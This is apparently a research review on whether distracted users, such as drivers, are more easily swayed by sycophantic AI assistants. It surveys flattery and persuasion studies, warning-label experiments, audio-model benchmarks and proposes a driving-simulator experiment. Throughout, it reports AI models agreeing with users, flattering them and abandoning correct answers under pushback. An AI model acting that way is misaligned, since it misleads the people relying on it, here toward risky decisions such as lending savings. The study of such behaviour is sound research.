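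More thinking does not always help, either. Hixon and Swann asked some women with negative self-views to consider why they were the kind of person they were. Even with 45 seconds to think, these women rated the praise well above the criticism (2.33 against −0.34). The researchers suggest that the women used the time to explain away what they disliked about themselves. An assistant that adds reasons might similarly lead an attentive driver to think about why the loan is right rather than whether it is.

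In the last experiment, men with negative self-views preferred the favourable evaluator when they had ten seconds to think, showed almost no preference with 45 seconds, and preferred the favourable evaluator again with three minutes. Hixon and Swann thought the men given three minutes realised that little was at stake in choosing someone for a short chat, and decided they might as well enjoy it. A decision about savings might not follow this pattern. The pattern itself is also uncertain, because the groups in these last two experiments contained only 9 to 14 people each.

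### Asking why someone is offering praise

Someone who cannot tell whether praise is accurate can still ask what the speaker stands to gain. Consumer researchers use the term "persuasion knowledge" for what people know about the motives and tactics of those who try to influence them. *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge* (Campbell and Kirmani, 2000) examined when people apply this knowledge to a salesperson. It compared customers, who were busy dealing with the salesperson, to observers, who only watched.

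When the salesperson had an obvious ulterior motive, customers and observers both used their persuasion knowledge. When the motive was less obvious, customers were less likely than observers to use it, and they thought the salesperson was more sincere. Chen Xing, in *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)*, explains that the timing of a compliment determined how obvious the motive was. A compliment before a purchase looks like an attempt to make the sale, but one given after the customer has paid could just be friendly.

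Campbell and Kirmani's explanation resembles the two-step account of praise. A customer automatically forms a favourable impression of a friendly salesperson, and correcting it takes effort because the customer has to consider the salesperson's motive. According to Chen's notes, reminding busy customers of persuasive motives made them more suspicious, even when the reminder had nothing to do with sales. They evidently knew about such motives already but had not thought of them.

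A voice assistant that praises the loan is probably like the salesperson whose customer has already paid, because it earns no commission if the driver lends the money. Its developer may benefit if pleasant answers bring people back, but a driver is unlikely to think of that while driving. If the assistant complimented the driver's taste while recommending something from its developer's shop, the motive would be easier to spot, and even a busy driver might become suspicious.

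The comparison between customers and observers doesn't isolate the effect of being busy, because the customers also received the compliment and may have wanted to believe it. Giving some customers a second task and others none would isolate that effect. Campbell and Kirmani were also interested in how people judged the salesperson, and a customer can find a salesperson sincere without buying anything.

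Some evidence also suggests that suspicion of flattery takes little effort. Florida State University (2007) describes a study in which people bought sunglasses at a kiosk. The clerks complimented some buyers before the purchase and others afterwards, and only chatted with the rest. The buyers were 102 students, and UBC News reports that they distrusted clerks who flattered them even when the compliment could no longer help make a sale. Main's *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions* reports a study of imagined purchases in which people complimented after paying were more suspicious than the situation warranted.

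The kiosk study examined whether people decide deliberately or automatically that a salesperson is untrustworthy. If suspicion of flattering clerks is automatic, busy shoppers should feel it too. But the study didn't test this directly, because it varied the timing of the compliment, not how busy the shoppers were. Suspicion of clerks may also have become automatic through years of shopping, and people have had much less practice with AI assistants. Participants in the political experiments by Rathje, Ye and colleagues, for example, regarded the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased.

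Even a suspicious person may go along with the speaker. *Sales and sincerity* (2008), a paper on word-of-mouth marketing, compared people who had friendship in mind when someone recommended a product with people who had a commercial relationship in mind. Those thinking of friendship judged the recommender less sincere but were more willing to accept the offer. The four studies in *Beyond Skepticism* show that using persuasion knowledge can make a source more credible. A driver might notice that the assistant is trying to please them, decide that this is what a helpful assistant does, and trust it more.

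### Flattery that people see through

Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta tested how people respond to plainly insincere flattery in *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010). HKUST, the Hong Kong university where they did the research, describes an experiment in which participants read a leaflet from a department store that praised their fashion sense, although the store obviously knew nothing about how they dressed. Some then had five seconds to answer each question about the store, while others could take as long as they liked. Those who had to hurry gave much more favourable answers about both the leaflet and the store's sincerity.

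Chan and Sengupta concluded that people first react favourably to flattery and then correct for it, but that the correction does not erase the initial reaction. The five-second limit gave people too little time to correct their answers.

Participants had a time limit for answering the questions but not for reading the leaflet. The experiment therefore shows how people respond when they have taken in a compliment but have no time to think again, not when they hear one while doing something else. A driver in heavy traffic, for example, may not take in enough of a compliment to feel flattered.

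In another experiment, participants chose between a coupon from the flattering store and one from a store whose leaflet contained no flattery. The flattering store's coupon was chosen by 54% of those who decided straight away and 80% of those who came back three days later to choose. The researchers suggest that participants found their deliberate correction harder to recall by then, so their first reaction guided the choice.

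If that is right, attention may protect people from flattery only for a while. Suppose praise moves a distracted driver one unit toward making the loan, both that evening and three days later. An attentive driver dismisses the praise and doesn't move that evening, but has also moved one unit three days later. If a neutral reply moves neither driver, the interaction effect falls from 1 that evening to 0 three days later. Distraction would then matter mainly if the driver sent the money that evening.

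Using a coupon is a trivial choice, and someone deciding about their savings might remember why they had dismissed the praise, or think the matter through again. At least one of the studies was also small, with responses from 55 students, according to HKUST. In the remaining experiment HKUST describes, unfavourable facts about the store, such as high prices, lowered people's considered opinions of it but not their first reactions. Writing about one of their own good traits before reading the leaflet did protect people from the flattery. Chan and Sengupta attributed this to people having less need of a compliment when they already felt good about themselves.

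### What warnings do to attentive users

To test whether suspicion helps, researchers can tell people in advance that an AI system is biased. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* with 2,610 people, who each discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. They instructed the chatbot, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, to treat whatever the person had done as reasonable and justified.

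Some participants saw no label above the chat, while others saw a banner throughout the conversation. One version of the banner said only that the chatbot was an AI, and it had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. Another added that the chatbot might agree with users and validate them even when they were wrong. The longest version also mentioned harm to people's relationships and well-being.

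The table shows how the two longer labels changed people's responses, in standard deviations, compared with no label.

| Label | Moral trust in the chatbot | Perceived objectivity | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May agree when you are wrong | −0.18 | −0.11 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| The same, plus the harm this can do | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

The labels made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective. Both changes were statistically significant, but those in the last two columns were not. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between how people see a sycophantic AI and how much it influences them, and that labels could give users a false sense of protection.

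That gap may be narrower than it sounds, because the labels reduced people's certainty that they were in the right by almost as much as they reduced perceived objectivity, though only the drop in perceived objectivity was statistically significant. Before the experiment, the researchers set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect they would consider important. The labels could have had an effect that large on feeling in the right, since the 95% confidence intervals ran to −0.19 and −0.20. The evidence that labels do not help is stronger for willingness to make amends, where the interval for the longest label allowed an improvement of at most 0.09, below the 0.15 threshold.

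The labels also made people only slightly more wary. Trust fell by 0.18 standard deviations, so a typical person who saw the label trusted the chatbot about as much as someone at the 43rd percentile of the group without a label. Even if wariness did reduce the chatbot's influence, a change this small might have too little effect for the experiment to detect. Because every participant talked to the sycophantic chatbot, the results also do not show how much influence a label could have removed.

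Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons why labels might fail. Sycophancy may work partly by making people feel understood and cared for, which the labels did not change. People may also believe that a bias affects others but not themselves. Finally, reading a label may make people feel that they understand the chatbot, so they rely on it more.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that a short warning reduced an AI's effect on people's political opinions by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). In two experiments, 3,208 Americans reported a political opinion, talked to an AI instructed to change it, and reported the opinion again. Some first read the warning that language models can have motives other than giving accurate information and may emphasise one side of an issue.

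In absolute terms, the reduction was about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Without a warning, opinions shifted by an average of 8.4 points, although this estimate is very uncertain (0.5 to 16.3). The researchers calculated a percentage for each topic and type of message before combining them, so the 48.1% does not equal one of these figures divided by the other. In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the AI would argue for, but this was no more effective than the general warning.

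The two papers have almost opposite results:

| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Orchinik and Rand |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI argued | That the user had behaved reasonably | Mostly against the user's opinion |
| What the warning described | A tendency to agree | Motives to persuade, and one-sided information |
| Effect on trust | Less trust in the chatbot | No significant change in trust in generative AI |
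| Effect on influence | No reliable change | About half as much |

One measure covered trust in a particular chatbot, and the other covered trust in generative AI in general. Still, a loss of trust is a poor guide to whether a warning has reduced an AI's influence.

The most important difference for the savings loan is probably which side the AI took. Orchinik and Rand's AI argued against everyone who had a clear opinion, and argued for or against at random when someone's opinion was near the middle of the scale. People whose opinion is challenged already want to find something wrong with the challenge, and a warning gives them a reason to look. Someone who hears that they were right has no such wish, even with a warning label above the chat.

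The topics also differ, but that may not be the explanation, because warnings seem to have failed against agreeable AI in politics as well as in personal conflicts. Ibrahim and colleagues cite 2026 work by Marvel and Ju in which warnings did not stop sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions.

The wording may matter too. According to Chen's notes, suspicion in Campbell and Kirmani's research depended on knowing about a persuader's motives, and general knowledge of persuasive tactics was not enough. The political warning mentioned that an AI could have motives, but the sycophancy labels described only what the chatbot might do. A label explaining that developers can profit from assistants that please their users might therefore work better, but neither experiment tested one.

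### Warnings for people who are busy

Both Ibrahim et al. and Orchinik and Rand excluded participants who failed an attention check, so even the warning that worked on these attentive people might not work on someone who is driving.

Older research suggests that using a warning takes attention. People often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Menon and Raghubir (2003) gave people information that should have led them to disregard this feeling of ease. People with enough mental resources did so, but the feeling still influenced the judgements of those without. Similarly, in *Sales and sincerity*, disclosing a recommender's financial motive changed people's opinion of the recommender only if they could give the conversation their full attention. The disclosure made that opinion more favourable, so a busy person might fail to credit the recommender's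 honesty as well as miss the warning.

If distracted people cannot use a warning, adding one to an assistant could create a positive interaction effect. Suppose that agreement moves both attentive and distracted drivers 0.2 points toward the loan, and that a warning halves this shift for attentive drivers but does nothing for distracted ones. The interaction effect would rise from zero to 0.1. Distracted drivers would be no worse off, but anyone who tested the warning only on attentive people would think it protected everyone.

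A warning might be easier to use if it came when it applied. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested a tool that detects manipulative tactics in a chatbot's replies. Some participants learned about the tactics before the conversation, and others received a warning when the tool detected one. In each case, some participants also had to write something, so that they could not just click past the warning. The share of participants who followed the AI's suggestions differed across these four groups and a group without warnings (p = 0.010), but this overall test does not identify which warnings helped.

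Having to write a response may make people think, but it also gives them another task. A driver could not safely write one, and even answering aloud would take attention from the road.

### How much protection there is to lose

The experiments with labels give some reason to doubt that distraction matters much in this way. If attentive people who know that an assistant tends to agree with them are influenced almost as much as people who don't know, then failing to notice this tendency should make distracted people only slightly easier to influence.

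The size of the loss depends on how many people would have become suspicious, and on how much their suspicion would have helped:

contribution to the interaction effect = (share of attentive users who become suspicious − share of distracted users who do) × reduction in influence when someone is suspicious

Suppose that 40% of attentive drivers become suspicious of the assistant's agreement but only 10% of distracted ones do, and that agreement moves an unsuspicious driver 0.2 points toward the loan. If suspicion makes no difference to its influence, the contribution is zero. If suspicion halves its influence, as the political warning did for an AI that argued against people, the contribution is:

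(0.4 − 0.1) × 0.1 = 0.03

Agreement would then move attentive drivers 0.16 points on average and distracted drivers 0.19, a difference that would be hard to detect.

Suspicion also cannot supply missing information. A driver who knows that the assistant approves of nearly everything can ignore its approval, but this does not tell them whether the relative will repay the loan. In Batista and Griffiths's number game, players who disregarded the default model's examples would not have become more confident in a wrong guess, but they would still have lacked the evidence to correct it.

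*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) used simulations to study how sycophancy could lead even a perfectly rational user to false beliefs. PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds* reports that warning the simulated users did not solve the problem. Real people may do worse because they don't reason perfectly, or better because they can stop talking to the chatbot and ask someone else.

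However, a driver who knows from a label that an assistant is biased could still fail to notice that none of its three reasons concerns repayment. An attentive driver could notice this without suspecting the assistant of anything. By reducing scrutiny, distraction might therefore remove a valuable protection even if labels are useless.

Suspicion may also be more effective when people form it themselves than when a label prompts it. A driver who catches the assistant praising two incompatible plans has seen the problem in their own conversation, and would find it harder to believe that it affects only other people. Some participants who saw no label may have become suspicious this way, in which case comparing them with participants who saw one would understate the effect of suspicion. Separating these possibilities would require measuring how suspicious each participant was, as well as recording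 which label they saw.

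## Spoken AI assistants

Most experiments on agreeable AI have used text, but a driver speaks to an assistant and listens to its replies. Speech could change what the assistant says, perhaps making it give in to the user more readily, and it could change how the replies affect the listener. The first effect is easier to study because researchers can play thousands of spoken questions to a model without recruiting anyone.

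### How audio models respond to pushback

*Hearing is Believing?* (Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues, 2026) introduces SYAUDIO, a benchmark for agreement bias in models that accept sound as input. The benchmark, released in January 2026, has 4,319 multiple-choice questions. Some are about recordings of speech, music and everyday sounds. The rest are maths problems and moral scenarios that a synthetic voice reads aloud.

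In most tests, a model answers a question and then receives a spoken or written reply from the user that contains no new evidence. The user may reject the answer, ask whether the model is sure, or tentatively suggest a different one. In another kind of test, the instruction presupposes a particular answer, for example by asking the model to analyse a recording "about" that answer. The researchers calculate how often the model abandons a right answer and how often it corrects a wrong one.

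The results depended heavily on the subject. In maths, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash abandoned only about 1% to 2% of their correct answers, whatever the cue. In questions about recordings, they abandoned 9% to 19% when the user suggested a wrong answer, and 40% to 54% when the instruction was worded as if a wrong answer were correct. A driver who asks for the quickest way to lend their savings to a relative also assumes that the loan is a good idea. Assistants might be less likely to challenge the loan in that case than if the driver asked whether to make it, although SYAUDIO contains no questions of this kind.

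Yao and colleagues also compared speech with text, using three models and the maths and moral questions. The table shows the averages.

| Question | User's cue | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | Written | 14.1% | 30.6% |
| Written | Spoken | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Spoken | Written | 18.5% | 19.1% |
| Spoken | Spoken | 41.5% | 22.7% |

The models abandoned correct answers about three times as often when everything was spoken as when everything was written. Gemini's rate rose from 3.6% in writing to 20.5% in speech, and the rate for Qwen2-Audio, an older open model, rose from 34.8% to 80.2%.

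It is less clear that speech made the models more agreeable. The first score counts any change of answer, including a change to a wrong option the user never mentioned. A more agreeable model should also have accepted more valid corrections, but the models accepted fewer when everything was spoken. Speech may instead have made them partly lose track of the question and become less sure of their answers.

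There is some evidence that the models were following the user. When the user suggested an answer, more than 60% of the models' changed answers matched it in 14 of 18 combinations of model, subject and type of cue. Random changes would have matched about a third of the time, since each question had three other options. But this check used written cues, so it does not establish whether the models also followed spoken ones.

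The effect of speech rate was much smaller. The researchers played the user's words to two models at half speed, normal speed and one and a half times normal speed. The share of correct answers that the models abandoned was 4.8 percentage points lower with slow speech than with normal speech, and 1.7 points higher with fast speech. About four in five comparisons followed this pattern. Fast speech also made the models slightly worse at accepting valid corrections, which again looks more like trouble understanding the speech than a tendency to agree.

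Background noise from a café or a forest had no consistent effect. The tests did not include road noise, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so a current assistant in a car may behave differently. The speech-rate test changed only the speed of the voice. A driver in a hurry would probably also choose different words, which could matter more.

### Statements, questions and hurried speech

*Ask Don't Tell*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested how a user's wording affects whether AI models agree. The researchers wrote the same claims as questions and as statements, on topics from hobbies to medicine, and had AI graders score three models' replies for sycophancy. Questions produced almost no sycophancy, while statements and other non-questions scored 24 percentage points higher. The models were also more sycophantic when the user sounded more certain. "I am convinced"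 drew more agreement than "I believe", which drew more than a plain statement.

This suggests the hypothesis that drivers might hear more agreement from an assistant because they may sound more certain than they are. A driver with little time to compose a question might announce that they are lending their savings to a relative, and leave out the doubts they would have typed at a desk. But AISI used synthetic written prompts with a single reply to each, and did not study what busy people say to assistants.

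Later work complicates the role of certainty. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 decisions, from naming a cat to choosing between job offers. Each decision had two defensible options, and Parikh asked about each in turn so that a model's preference between them would cancel out. The models could answer only yes or no. The table shows how often they said yes.

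| Wording | Neutral question | Ending in "right?" | Ending in "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Luna the better choice? (naming one option) | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| Is Luna the better choice? (naming both options) | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| Should I go with Luna? | 71% | 54% | 75% |

Nearly every model agreed more with a tentative "maybe?" than with a confident "right?". This may be partly because "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" can mean that Luna *might* be better, and a model could agree with that for either name. The gap was smaller, but still present, for "I should go with Luna, maybe?", which is less open to that reading.

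That seems to contradict AISI's finding, but Parikh also tested a firmer statement: "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" This raised agreement by an average of 24 points over the neutral question, and agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models. So the models responded to how the user expressed a preference as well as how certain the user sounded. A driver may hear more agreement if they say they have decided to make the loan, and less if they end with "right?", particularly from a newer model.

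The hypothesis about hurried speech depends on which options a question names as well as on certainty. The models said yes to 48% of neutral questions that named one option, but to only 31% of those that named both. A distracted driver might mention the loan but not alternatives such as lending a smaller sum. "Should I lend it?" is also a natural short question, and the equivalent wording in Parikh's test drew the most agreement of the three neutral questions.

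However, people sometimes say more when they speak than when they type. In *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation*, Modi Jain and Wang (2026) analysed 957 debates between business students and an AI that took the opposing side. Students used about 263 more words per debate when they spoke. They repeated themselves more but also covered a wider range of ideas, even after the researchers adjusted for the extra words.

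The students chose whether to speak or type, so the choice itself may explain some of the difference. Most used both at different times, which let the researchers compare each student's spoken debates with their own typed ones. If the result carries over to a calm conversation about money, a person who speaks might mention the relative's income or an earlier unpaid loan, giving the assistant more information. A driver speaking in traffic might leave those details out. The difference between hurried and unhurried speech could then be greater than the difference between speech and text.

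All of this concerns how much agreement a user hears, which is a separate matter from the interaction effect.

### Ten-minute conversations about feminism

In an October 2026 experiment on how spoken conversations affect listeners' opinions, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (*The AI's Poker Face*, 2026) asked 616 people in the UK to rate feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Most then talked to GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes, just over ten on average, and answered again. They could interrupt it, and it kept its replies short.

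The researchers told the AI to maintain either that feminism had not gone far enough or that it had gone too far, or they gave it no position. They did not tell it to be persuasive, and it could give up an assigned position it could not defend. A control group of 164 people recorded a short statement of their own views instead of talking to an AI. This let the researchers separate the effect of the conversation from that of thinking about the topic.

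The table shows how far each group's opinions moved compared with the control group's, after adjusting for starting opinions. A negative number means a move toward "not far enough".

| The AI's position | People | Shift in opinion | Sycophantic conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None assigned | 164 | −0.37 | 98.2% |
| Not far enough | 151 | −0.96 | 87.4% |
| Too far | 137 | +0.38 | 86.9% |

All three shifts were statistically significant. Even when the AI was assigned no position, it moved people toward the view that feminism had not gone far enough, which suggests that it leaned that way by default.

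If the AI had simply reinforced what people already thought, their opinions should have moved further apart. They moved closer together when the AI had no assigned position. In the control group, each point of difference between two people's starting opinions became about 1.02 points by the end. Among those who talked to this AI, it became about 0.90:

1.02 − 0.12 = 0.90

Two people who started six points apart would therefore end about 6.1 points apart after recording their views, but only 5.4 apart after talking to the AI. Conlon and Schwardmann found a similar narrowing when people consulted an ordinary model about economic choices. In both cases, the model moved users away from their initial positions even though it tended to accommodate them.

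Sycophancy was related to how people experienced the conversation, but not to how far their opinions moved. On scales from 0 to 10, people in sycophantic conversations rated the AI's arguments 2.65 points closer to their own beliefs, the conversation 1.70 points more persuasive, and their feelings afterward 1.90 points more positive. Frantzi and colleagues conclude that the arguments changed opinions, while the accommodation made the conversation feel agreeable.

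The AI's arguments seem to have differed in quality. It introduced outside evidence in 98% of conversations when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, and in 88% when it argued that feminism had gone too far. It addressed the person's own reasons in 85% and 52% of conversations, respectively. When arguing "too far", it also relied more on cautious language and changes of subject, and it moved opinions less. But the researchers did not vary the quality of the arguments separately, and people may also have been more reluctant to report a move toward "too far".

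### What the lack of a link can show

The experiment assigned the AI's position at random, but not its sycophancy. The AI may have been more accommodating with people who were friendly or who already agreed with it. Such people might also have found it more persuasive no matter how it behaved, so sycophancy may not have caused the higher ratings.

Sycophancy also hardly varied. Based on the percentages, only about 40 of the 452 conversations were not sycophantic, including three with the AI that had no assigned position. The estimated effect of sycophancy on opinion was −0.05 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.54 to 0.44. That range includes effects as large as the shift the AI produced when it argued that feminism had gone too far.

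Sycophancy could also reinforce everyone's views and still have an average effect near zero, because people who thought feminism had gone too far would move up the scale while those who thought the opposite would move down. A better test is whether starting opinions predicted final ones more strongly in sycophantic conversations. The estimated difference was slightly in the opposite direction (−0.13, with an interval of about −0.31 to 0.05). Even at the upper end of that interval, sycophancy would push someone who started three points from the middle only 0.15 points further out. This is better evidence against strong reinforcement, although it still relies on the same 40 or so conversations for comparison.

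The study's definition of sycophancy is also broader than agreement bias. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro coded the transcripts and counted a conversation as sycophantic if it showed at least two signs of excessive accommodation, such as repeated enthusiastic praise or disagreement that the AI softened or dropped. An AI that argued against the person could therefore still count as sycophantic if it did so gently. In Sun and Wang's terms, the measure captured much of the AI's demeanour as well as its stance.

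The researchers checked Gemini's coding against a human coder's on 19 transcripts, and the two agreed on 18. But the human had judged 18 of the 19 to be sycophantic, so a program that labelled every transcript sycophantic would also have agreed on 18. The check therefore provides little evidence about whether Gemini could recognise the rare conversations that were not sycophantic, on which the comparison depends.

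The most important limit for the question about distraction is that participants had nothing else to do. The researchers also excluded people who failed attention checks. These attentive listeners seem to have responded mainly to the arguments, as the elaboration likelihood model would predict. A driver who could not follow the arguments might mainly come away with the impression that the conversation had gone well and that the assistant shared their view. It is unknown whether that impression would affect the loan, and the results from attentive listeners cannot rule it out.

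### Speech compared with text

A smaller experiment also found that a speaking AI can change opinions. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), 24 people held a four-turn spoken conversation with OpenAI's GPT-5. The AI argued against the side each person had leaned toward on a debating proposition, such as whether social media makes people stupid. Their opinions moved further toward the AI's side than those of a control group that discussed an unrelated topic (p = 0.002).

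People who typed were also persuaded, but the study does not show whether speech or text is more persuasive. The researchers recruited some of the groups at different times, and the spoken group was small. Its members could also see a transcript during the conversation and read any argument they had missed, which a driver cannot safely do.

Frantzi and colleagues say there is sparse evidence on whether voice agents are more persuasive than text agents. Their study had no text group, so it shows that a spoken AI can persuade people but not whether speech makes it more persuasive. They also gave the AI the same cheerful voice in every conversation. Cheng and colleagues found that a warm tone had no detectable effect on people's judgements of a dispute, but their participants read the replies instead of hearing them. A voice can convey warmth and confidence even when its words are neutral. Frantzi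 and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Voorveld and colleagues in which matching a voice's intonation to the structure of its message improved people's attitude to a brand.

Distraction may also affect listeners differently from readers, because readers set their own pace. A reader who stops for five seconds to consider the point about bank fees will find the next reason still on the screen. A spoken assistant keeps talking. At 150 words a minute, it says about 12 words in those five seconds, so a listener absorbed in the first reason may miss part of the second. If driving makes the same thought take ten seconds, the assistant says about 25 words, which could be an entire reason.

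Distraction could therefore affect readers and listeners differently. A distracted reader might think more slowly but still cover the whole reply, while a distracted listener would have to choose between thinking about one point and hearing the next. The students in the 1976 tuition experiments listened to a recording, so those results may apply better to a voice assistant than to a chatbot on a screen. Unlike those students, the driver can ask for a repeat, but only if they realise they missed something important.

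Speech may also make omissions harder to notice. Someone reading the savings reply can reread all three reasons and see that none concerns repayment. A listener has to remember the first two while hearing the third, then compare all three with what a good answer would have covered. Driving competes for the same working memory, so a driver might understand each reason and still not notice that repayment was missing. If this inference from how listening works is right, tests with written replies could underestimate how much attention a user needs to recognise a one-sided spoken answer.

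## An experiment that would test the question

No known experiment has varied both an AI assistant's agreement and the listener's attention. The closest precedent, *What Triggers Social Responses to Flattering Computers?* (Lee, 2010), examined whether people respond to a computer's flattery as if it came from a person because the computer seems human or because they respond without thinking. It tested whether cognitive busyness changed how much people attributed social qualities to the computer. But the computer praised people's performance rather than endorsing a plan, and judging a computer is different from deciding what to do with one's savings.

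More recent work has put chatbot users under load without varying how much the chatbot agreed with them. In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), some people had a complex dialogue with a chatbot before making a choice. When dividing up a budget, they favored the existing arrangement slightly more than people did without the extra load. In a choice between investments, neither the load nor the existing arrangement made a difference. Load evidently does not magnify every bias, so an experiment on agreement could well find no effect.

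### Eight versions of one conversation

Such an experiment could use a small version of the family loan. Each participant receives £10 and may lend it to another participant, who can repay it with interest or keep it. The researchers ask which way the participant is leaning, as Conlon and Schwardmann did, and continue with those who lean toward lending. The participant tells a voice assistant about the plan and hears an answer. Three things vary at random:

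- **The answer** is agreeable or neutral. The agreeable one approves of the plan, compliments the participant's judgement and gives four reasons to lend. The neutral one takes no side and gives two reasons for lending and two against.
- **Attention** is full or divided. Participants sit in a driving simulator, where the car either drives itself or needs steering.
- **The reasons** are sound or unsound. "You would earn interest if they repay" is sound. "A stranger has no reason to cheat you" is not.

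Crossing the three factors gives eight groups. Both answers should have the same voice, length and level of detail. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, the researchers confirmed that their agreeable and neutral assistants behaved as intended by analysing the replies and by asking participants how they perceived them. The wording could follow Sun and Wang's. When someone worried about the safety of self-driving cars, their complimentary, agreeing assistant called the concern thoughtful and the person responsible, while their neutral, balanced one replied that safety was a core issue and that the technology had both benefits and risks.

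The neutral answer needs reasons of the same quality on both sides. Suppose that each sound reason leads an attentive listener to one thought in favour of the side it supports, and each unsound reason to one objection to that side. Four sound reasons for lending then produce four favourable thoughts, and four unsound ones produce four unfavourable thoughts. In the neutral answer, the thoughts cancel out whether the reasons are sound or unsound. But if the researchers paired unsound reasons for lending with sound reasons against it, the neutral answer would also produce four unfavourable thoughts. The two answers would then differ only in the approval and the compliment, and thought disruption would predict no interaction effect.

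Varying the quality of the reasons also prevents a misleading null result. If distraction strengthened agreement bias by 0.15 standard deviations when the reasons were unsound and weakened it by the same amount when they were sound, the average effect in a study that mixed sound and unsound reasons equally would be zero.

### What each account predicts

The table shows the interaction effect that each account predicts (positive if agreement sways distracted people more) and other evidence that would support that account.

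| Account | Sound reasons | Unsound reasons | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought disruption | Negative | Positive | Distracted people recognise the reasons but list fewer thoughts about them |
| Agreement as a simple cue | Positive | Positive, and about as large | Distracted people know which side the assistant took and follow it whatever the reasons |
| Unchecked praise | Positive | Positive | Distracted people list fewer doubts about the compliment or the assistant's sincerity |
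| Failure to take the message in | Negative if agreement sways attentive people | Negative if agreement sways attentive people, positive if it puts them off | Distracted people cannot recognise the reasons or say which side the assistant took |

The last account predicts two possible signs because an answer has no effect on distracted people who don't take it in. The interaction effect is then zero minus the effect on attentive people. If unsound reasons turn attentive people against the loan, this account predicts the same two signs as thought disruption, and only a test of what people took in can distinguish the two accounts.

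It is also hard to tell whether distracted people are using agreement as a cue or failing to check the praise. The experiments by Hixon and Swann suggest a way to separate the two. If distraction works by stopping people from comparing praise with their view of themselves, it should matter most for those who think they are bad with money. The researchers could ask participants how good they think they are with money before the conversation, among other questions so that it did not stand out. A follow-up could vary the compliment separately from the approval.

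More than one account may be right. When the reasons are sound, a stronger cue could offset the effect of thought disruption, leaving an interaction effect near zero. When the reasons are unsound, the cue could add to that effect, making the interaction large and positive. No single account predicts this pattern.

### A task that leaves the words audible

The second task should take up attention without preventing participants from hearing or understanding the assistant. Steering does this because it occupies the eyes and hands. Silently repeating a number could interfere with understanding speech, and a noisy task could make the answer impossible to hear.

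*Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) shows how to study listening under load in a laboratory. Participants first became familiar with the genuine voices. They then judged 24 audio clips played through speakers, once with no other task and once while a second task occupied their working memory, in varying order. Participants in the loan experiment should also hear the assistant say something unrelated first, so that getting used to a synthetic voice does not add to the load.

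Load tasks can fail, especially online. In *Why Combining Text and Visualization Could Improve Bayesian Reasoning* (2023), participants had to remember a pattern while working on another problem, but the task revealed no differences in load between the formats being compared. The researchers suspected that it was too easy, or that some people had written the pattern down. They suggested adjusting the difficulty to each person's ability, or using a task that doesn't rely on memory. A steering task would allow both, because participants can't make it easier by taking notes, and practice drives would let the experimenters set the difficulty for each person.

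The task should be hard enough that people have trouble thinking about the reasons but can still repeat most of them. A pilot study could find this level by making the road gradually harder. If people cannot repeat the reasons, the task is too hard, and the experiment can test only the last row of the table.

A bonus for accurate steering would keep talking to the assistant secondary to driving, as it is for a real driver. Conlon and Schwardmann offered a bonus to participants whose conversations with the chatbot were the most engaged and on-topic. That made sense in a study of advice, but here it would encourage people to neglect their steering.

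### Recorded or live answers

A recorded answer ensures that distracted and attentive participants get the same words. A live assistant is more realistic, but distracted people might say different things to it and get more approval in return.

Conlon and Schwardmann faced a similar problem, because what their chatbot said depended partly on what participants told it. They therefore also rated its responses to 60 standard opening messages, two for each task. This gave them a measure of the chatbot's sycophancy that participants had not influenced, but it did not make the conversations themselves any more alike.

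A recording also avoids the small losses that occur when live systems fail. Conlon and Schwardmann had to leave out 20 of 10,039 conversations because the chatbot never replied. In the second study in *Just the Facts* (2026), which tested AI conversations about conspiracy beliefs, 8 of the 26 people who dropped out did so after the first connection to the AI failed.

The main experiment should therefore use recordings, and a smaller one could then test a live assistant. *ChatGPT on the Road* (2025) compared these two kinds of assistant, one scripted and one based on ChatGPT, in a driving study. Both had the same voice, and the researchers hid the equipment behind the driver's seat so that its appearance would not affect people's opinions. If the interaction effect were larger with a live assistant, one reason could be that drivers said different things, and the transcripts would show whether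 they did.

### What people heard and what they thought

The researchers need to confirm that steering took up attention. They could combine workload ratings with the detection response task that driving researchers use. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior* also combined ratings with behaviour. Response times need careful interpretation because people in that study who took longer to respond remembered more of the earlier dialogue (a correlation of 0.32), which the paper interprets as a sign of extra attention.

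In a comprehension test, participants would say which side the assistant took and pick out its reasons from a list that includes some it never gave. They should take the test after they decide about the money, because reading a list of reasons could start them thinking again.

Between the decision and the test, participants would write down the thoughts they had during the assistant's answer. Coders who don't know which group each participant was in would mark each thought as favourable or unfavourable, and as about the loan or the assistant. Thought disruption concerns the thoughts about the loan, while unchecked praise mostly concerns those about the assistant.

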